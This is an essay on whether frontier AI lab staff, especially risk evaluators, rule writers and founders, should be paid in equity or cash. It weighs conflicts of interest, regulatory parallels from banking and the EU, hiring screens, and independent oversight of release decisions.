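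Another participant proposed paying evaluators nothing until they were proved right, then giving them a huge prize. Someone pointed out in reply that this would exclude good evaluators who need an income, and that anyone who offered them money in the meantime could influence them. It would also fail to reward the most useful warnings, because if a lab believes the evaluator and never releases the model, nobody may ever find out whether the model would have caused a disaster.

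## Who has the strongest reason to refuse?

The reason to refuse equity grows with a person's influence over safety decisions. If a product engineer and a risk evaluator each sell $1 million of shares and give the money to the same charity, the two gifts do the same amount of good. But it is more dangerous for the evaluator to hold shares, because a biased evaluator can cause a bad release, which a biased engineer can rarely do.

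Carlsmith (2025) writes in a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that someone with influence over a lab's safety decisions can much more directly affect how the lab trades safety against the value of its equity.

Suppose owning shares gives everyone at a lab a one in ten chance of supporting a dangerous release they would otherwise have opposed. The earlier guesses were that opposition from an engineer with little influence makes the company half a percentage point more likely to stop, and opposition from an evaluator makes it 10 points more likely. A founder who decides alone can stop the release. Owning shares would then lead to the release in about one in 2,000 such cases for the engineer, one in 100 for the evaluator and one in ten for the founder.

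The size of the holding is harder to weigh, because a larger holding is a stronger temptation but also more to give up. Refusal becomes more reasonable as the holding grows if the employee would spend the money on themselves, because each extra million matters less to them than the last. But for someone who would donate nearly all of it, a larger holding increases both the conflict of interest and the good they could do, so their decision should depend mostly on their influence.

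### From product engineer to founder

Suppose Maya builds billing software at a frontier lab. Refusing equity would cost her a lot of money and make the lab's models hardly any safer. She could afford to refuse, since Fore reports that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 in August 2026, but that isn't a reason to do it. Engineers have influence as a group, as OpenAI's staff showed when they brought back Sam Altman. But Maya can't change how the group uses that influence by refusing alone, because thousands of her colleagues would still own shares.

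Risk evaluators seldom make the final decision on a release, but they supply the evidence for it. If an evaluator at Anthropic explains away a worrying result, the officers who approve the release and the company's trustees may never hear about it. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to refuse equity, even if several people above them could overrule their reports.

People who write the rules for a model's behaviour, as Carlsmith does for Claude, influence safety less visibly. Suppose Claude notices possible fraud during a long task for a business. The writers could instruct it to stop and ask, or to carry on unless the evidence is strong. Frequent stops would annoy customers, while carrying on would sometimes help a criminal. Nobody can look up the right threshold, so a writer with millions of dollars in shares might choose a slightly more profitable one and sincerely think it more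 sensible. Claude would then apply it in an enormous number of conversations.

Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, so outsiders can object if a rule looks too convenient. They usually can't check a risk evaluation as easily. A rule writer probably has a slightly weaker reason to refuse equity than an evaluator who signs off on models, but a much stronger one than Maya has.

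Founders who approve releases have the most influence and the largest holdings, but refusing new equity would hardly reduce their conflict of interest. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each received grants of about 4.3 million options and restricted stock units in 2026, less than 2 percent of what each of them holds.

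Selling everything wouldn't make a founder impartial either. In 2024, when Holden Karnofsky was about to join a policy think tank, Adam Scholl suggested to him that he might be among the ten people with the most to lose financially from a pause in AI. Scholl asked whether Karnofsky was trying to reduce the conflict, for example by converting the equity into cash. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) replied that his wife, Daniela Amodei, had no current plan to sell all her shares. He wrote that the decision was hers and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also thought selling them would make little difference, because he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company. This applies even more to the president herself, because someone who has spent years building a company wants it to succeed whether or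 not they own any of it.

Founders also make the decisions with the most room for bias. An evaluator can limit bias by agreeing to a pass mark before running a test. But Karnofsky, speaking only for himself in an interview quoted under Carlsmith's post, said that no particular level of capability would make him pause. If a model might be able to take over the world and might want to, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, which he called an "inherently difficult political judgement".

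On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, puts his fortune at more than $25 billion. The promise may well be sincere, but it takes effect only if Anthropic stops believing AI can be built safely, and his shares give him a reason to keep believing it. Founders can reduce this conflict of interest more by sharing the decision whether to stop with people who own no stock than by refusing another grant.

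### Should labs pay risk evaluators in cash?

Scholl proposes paying risk evaluators in cash, so that they would not have to choose between their independence and most of their pay. This would work much better for safety staff and testers than for company leaders, whom Scholl also had in mind, because leaders already own so much stock.

Bank regulators adopted a similar idea after the 2008 financial crisis. Principles published in April 2009 by the FSB, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, require banks to keep their risk-control staff independent. Banks should set these employees' pay independently of the business areas they oversee, and at a level that reflects the job's importance. Someone who checks a bank's bond traders could still own shares in the bank, because bond trading is only one part of it. But Anthropic sells little besides its models, so an evaluator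 there who receives company stock is not paid independently of the business they oversee.

The European Union has a vaguer standard for AI. The safety chapter of its code of practice, which the European Commission says concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, gives examples of a healthy risk culture. One is that staff who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to do so without bias. The chapter leaves companies to work out what those incentives should be.

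The commenter who feared that colleagues would ignore an evaluator paid in cash also worried that setting evaluators apart might lead them to see themselves as part of a rival "AI safety" tribe.

This could happen, but pay is only a small part of what makes someone a colleague. Companies pay their sales staff commission and still treat them as colleagues. Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that loyalty can also make evaluators less accurate, so an evaluator who feels like part of the team may be more persuasive but worse at judging the model.

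The same commenter favoured paying evaluators in cash, given what AI companies are like, but thought there would be a pretty good case for ordinary equity if evaluators were all incorruptible and completely altruistic.

Another participant responded to the objection that evaluators are hard to define by saying that labs should define the role anyway, and that it's probably obvious who counts. The person who signs a risk report obviously does, but it's less obvious whether to include the engineer who builds the testing software or the manager who gives the evaluators two weeks instead of six.

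Banks in Britain and the EU have for years had to list their "material risk takers", whose pay must follow special rules. A lab could make a similar list, starting with everyone who signs a risk report or can block a release, then adding whoever controls those people's deadlines, pay and promotions. Without that second group, an evaluator paid in cash might still depend on a boss with $50 million in stock.

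Cash pay could also discourage people from moving between evaluation and other work. Suppose Maya is considering becoming an evaluator for two years, which would pay her $1.5 million a year in cash instead of the same amount in stock. If the share price tripled in that time, she would miss a $3 million gain on the first year's grant alone. She might reasonably decide to stay in her current job, and the lab would miss out on an evaluator who knew its products well.

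Some of this reluctance might be useful. Oyer and Schaefer's results suggest that stock attracts people optimistic about the company, so evaluators willing to take cash may be a little more sceptical than their colleagues. The lab could also pay a premium in cash to attract the people it most wants.

An evaluator who hopes to join the team whose model they are judging has a reason to please that team, even if both jobs pay in cash. A lab could reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to wait about six months after judging a team's model before joining that team.

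### Four questions about pay

Carlsmith replied to Scholl by separating four questions about what labs and their staff should do. Suppose a lab currently pays each safety researcher and each researcher who builds its models $500,000 in salary and $1.5 million in stock a year. The table shows what each would receive under the four policies.

| Policy | Safety researcher | Researcher who builds models |
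|---|---|---|
| Cash for all staff | $2 million in cash | $2 million in cash |
| Cash of equal value for safety staff | $2 million in cash | $500,000 in cash, $1.5 million in stock |
| Lower pay for safety staff | $500,000 in cash | $500,000 in cash, $1.5 million in stock |
| Informal pressure on safety staff to refuse equity | $500,000 in cash for those who give in | $500,000 in cash, $1.5 million in stock |

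**Paying all staff in cash instead of equity** would remove the most bias. An evaluator's colleagues would no longer have a financial reason for optimism, and employees who signed a future letter to the board would have no shares to protect. But the cost in cash would be enormous, especially for a lab that is losing money.

Scholl essentially proposes paying safety staff in cash of equal value instead of equity. This is affordable, and no one would have to take a pay cut to do safety work.

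Paying safety staff less is hard to defend as a goal, but a lab could do so by accident. If it stopped granting equity to evaluators and didn't raise their salaries enough to compensate, it could claim to have followed Scholl's advice while making evaluation one of its worst-paid technical jobs.

**Informal pressure** would leave the lab's official pay unchanged. Safety staff would feel they ought to turn down their equity, and would get nothing in return for doing so.

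Someone can support replacing a safety researcher's equity with cash of equal value and still oppose this pressure. The replacement costs the researcher nothing on the day of the grant, while refusing equity without compensation costs them three quarters of their pay. Carlsmith worries about lower pay because many strong AI researchers may be interested in safety and also care a lot about money. He expects their number to grow as the dangers of AI become more prominent. Pressure to take a voluntary cut could drive the same people away.

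Suppose the lab has 50 evaluators, and 20 of them respond to the pressure by moving to teams that build models. Those 20 still own stock, and they are now making the models more capable, which gives the remaining 30 evaluators more to check.

Those 30 would be unusually hard to tempt with money, and for a few final decisions they might be better than the original 50. But evaluating a frontier model takes a lot of skilled work, and a small team can miss a danger through lack of time as easily as a larger one can through bias. Pressure also works poorly on people like Priya, who trust their own judgement and see no need to protect it.

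Carlsmith notes that the pressure could apply to all employees rather than only to those in safety roles. This would at least avoid penalising people for choosing safety work, but it would probably have little effect on those who joined mainly for the money.

Pressure to refuse equity seems fairer when the employee is already very rich. An evaluator who is among the 600 or so early Anthropic employees with more than $100 million doesn't need another grant. But colleagues who want the evaluator to be impartial should care much more about whether the evaluator sells the shares he or she already has.

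Carlsmith also pointed out that refusing equity might be valuable partly because it encourages a norm, and he wasn't sure which norm would be best. An employee who refuses equity and accepts a pay cut may make colleagues feel they should do the same. An employee who instead asks the lab for cash of equal value, and tells colleagues about the request, would encourage the policy Scholl wants. The request would be useful even if the lab said no, because other evaluators could then ask together.

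### Can a lab hire people whom equity won't sway?

If labs could identify incorruptible people, they would have less need to change how they pay employees. Anthropic once had an advantage here, because most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. But as its staff grew to more than 5,000, it sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture, according to five people familiar with the company, three of them former employees, quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

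Anthropic tries to find such people with an interview question about its stock falling to zero. Axios reports that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled a version in which the stock collapsed because the company had abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions but no fixed script, which may be why other applicants remembered only a general question about safety and revenue.

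Candidates learn from the question that they could lose everything for the sake of safety, so those who join have less reason to feel cheated if it happens. A thoughtful answer may also show that the candidate understands why a company might have to stop.

Anthropic can't tell from a candidate's interview answer what they would do with $10 million at stake. The question is now public, and Axios cites reports that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates would put safety first. All 30 give a good answer, but so do 60 of the other 70, because they know what Anthropic wants to hear. Only a third of the candidates who pass would then put safety first, barely more than the 30 percent among all candidates.

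The question may even count against honest people. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy if the stock fell to zero, and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer. This is only one person's impression. But someone can be unhappy about losing a fortune and still support the decision that caused the loss, and a lab should want evaluators who will admit awkward facts.

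A choice between cash and stock of equal value would be more informative, because it has consequences for the candidate. Even so, someone might choose cash because they want to buy a house or think the shares are overpriced. Anthropic also doesn't negotiate its offers, according to an Axios source familiar with the process, so an ordinary candidate who asks for a no-stock package there will probably have to accept the standard terms or decline the equity.

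Candidates may have more influence when they turn a job down. Fore reports that Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they rejected why they preferred Anthropic. He says that a rival that hears the same reason about five times often adopts the practice behind it. If one lab paid its evaluators in cash, recruits who joined for that reason could put the same pressure on its competitors. An evaluator who rejects an offer from Anthropic because of the equity could also tell Anthropic why.

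### People without a stake in the decision

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders discusses who should take part in decisions where there are reasonable arguments that one option risks a disaster, such as whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI working on how to keep advanced AI under control, argues that companies should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for such decisions. At minimum, he says, they should involve people without a conflict of interest and not leave the decision entirely to people with "vast amounts of money and/or power at stake".

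The reference to power matters at OpenAI. While Saunders was there, the company adopted a framework for judging how dangerous its models were. A Safety Advisory Group would advise on releases, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, could override it. Altman owned no equity, so he would have had no conflict of interest under a rule that covered only shares, but he would still have had one under Saunders's principle because of the power he stood to gain.

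Saunders also doubts that people who have put years into building something and making it safe can think critically enough about its risks. This would apply to many safety researchers, including those paid in cash, since someone who designed a model's safeguards won't want to conclude that they don't work.

Independent outsiders need to be hard to remove and free to speak, and they need either a vote or a right to publish their objections. Saunders points out that OpenAI could have fired a member of the advisory group who disagreed, then used the exit papers to stop that person from telling the public or the government.

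He also wants the benefits of a risky decision to exceed its costs by a large margin. Benefits only 1.1 times the costs would not justify it, but benefits ten times the costs might. This margin gives some protection against biased evaluators. If their shares led them to estimate the costs at a third of their true size, a release that seemed to have benefits ten times its costs would still have benefits more than three times its costs. The margin would not be enough if they had put a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe at one in a million, because that understates the risk a thousandfold.

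Anthropic partly follows Saunders's principle, since its trustees own no shares and must approve some of its riskier decisions. But trustees who get biased evidence can approve a dangerous model in good faith, and nobody may notice the mistake. If founders get honest evidence and ignore it, the evaluators will know and can tell the trustees. So a lab has good reason to start with its evaluators' pay, even though its founders have far more money at stake.
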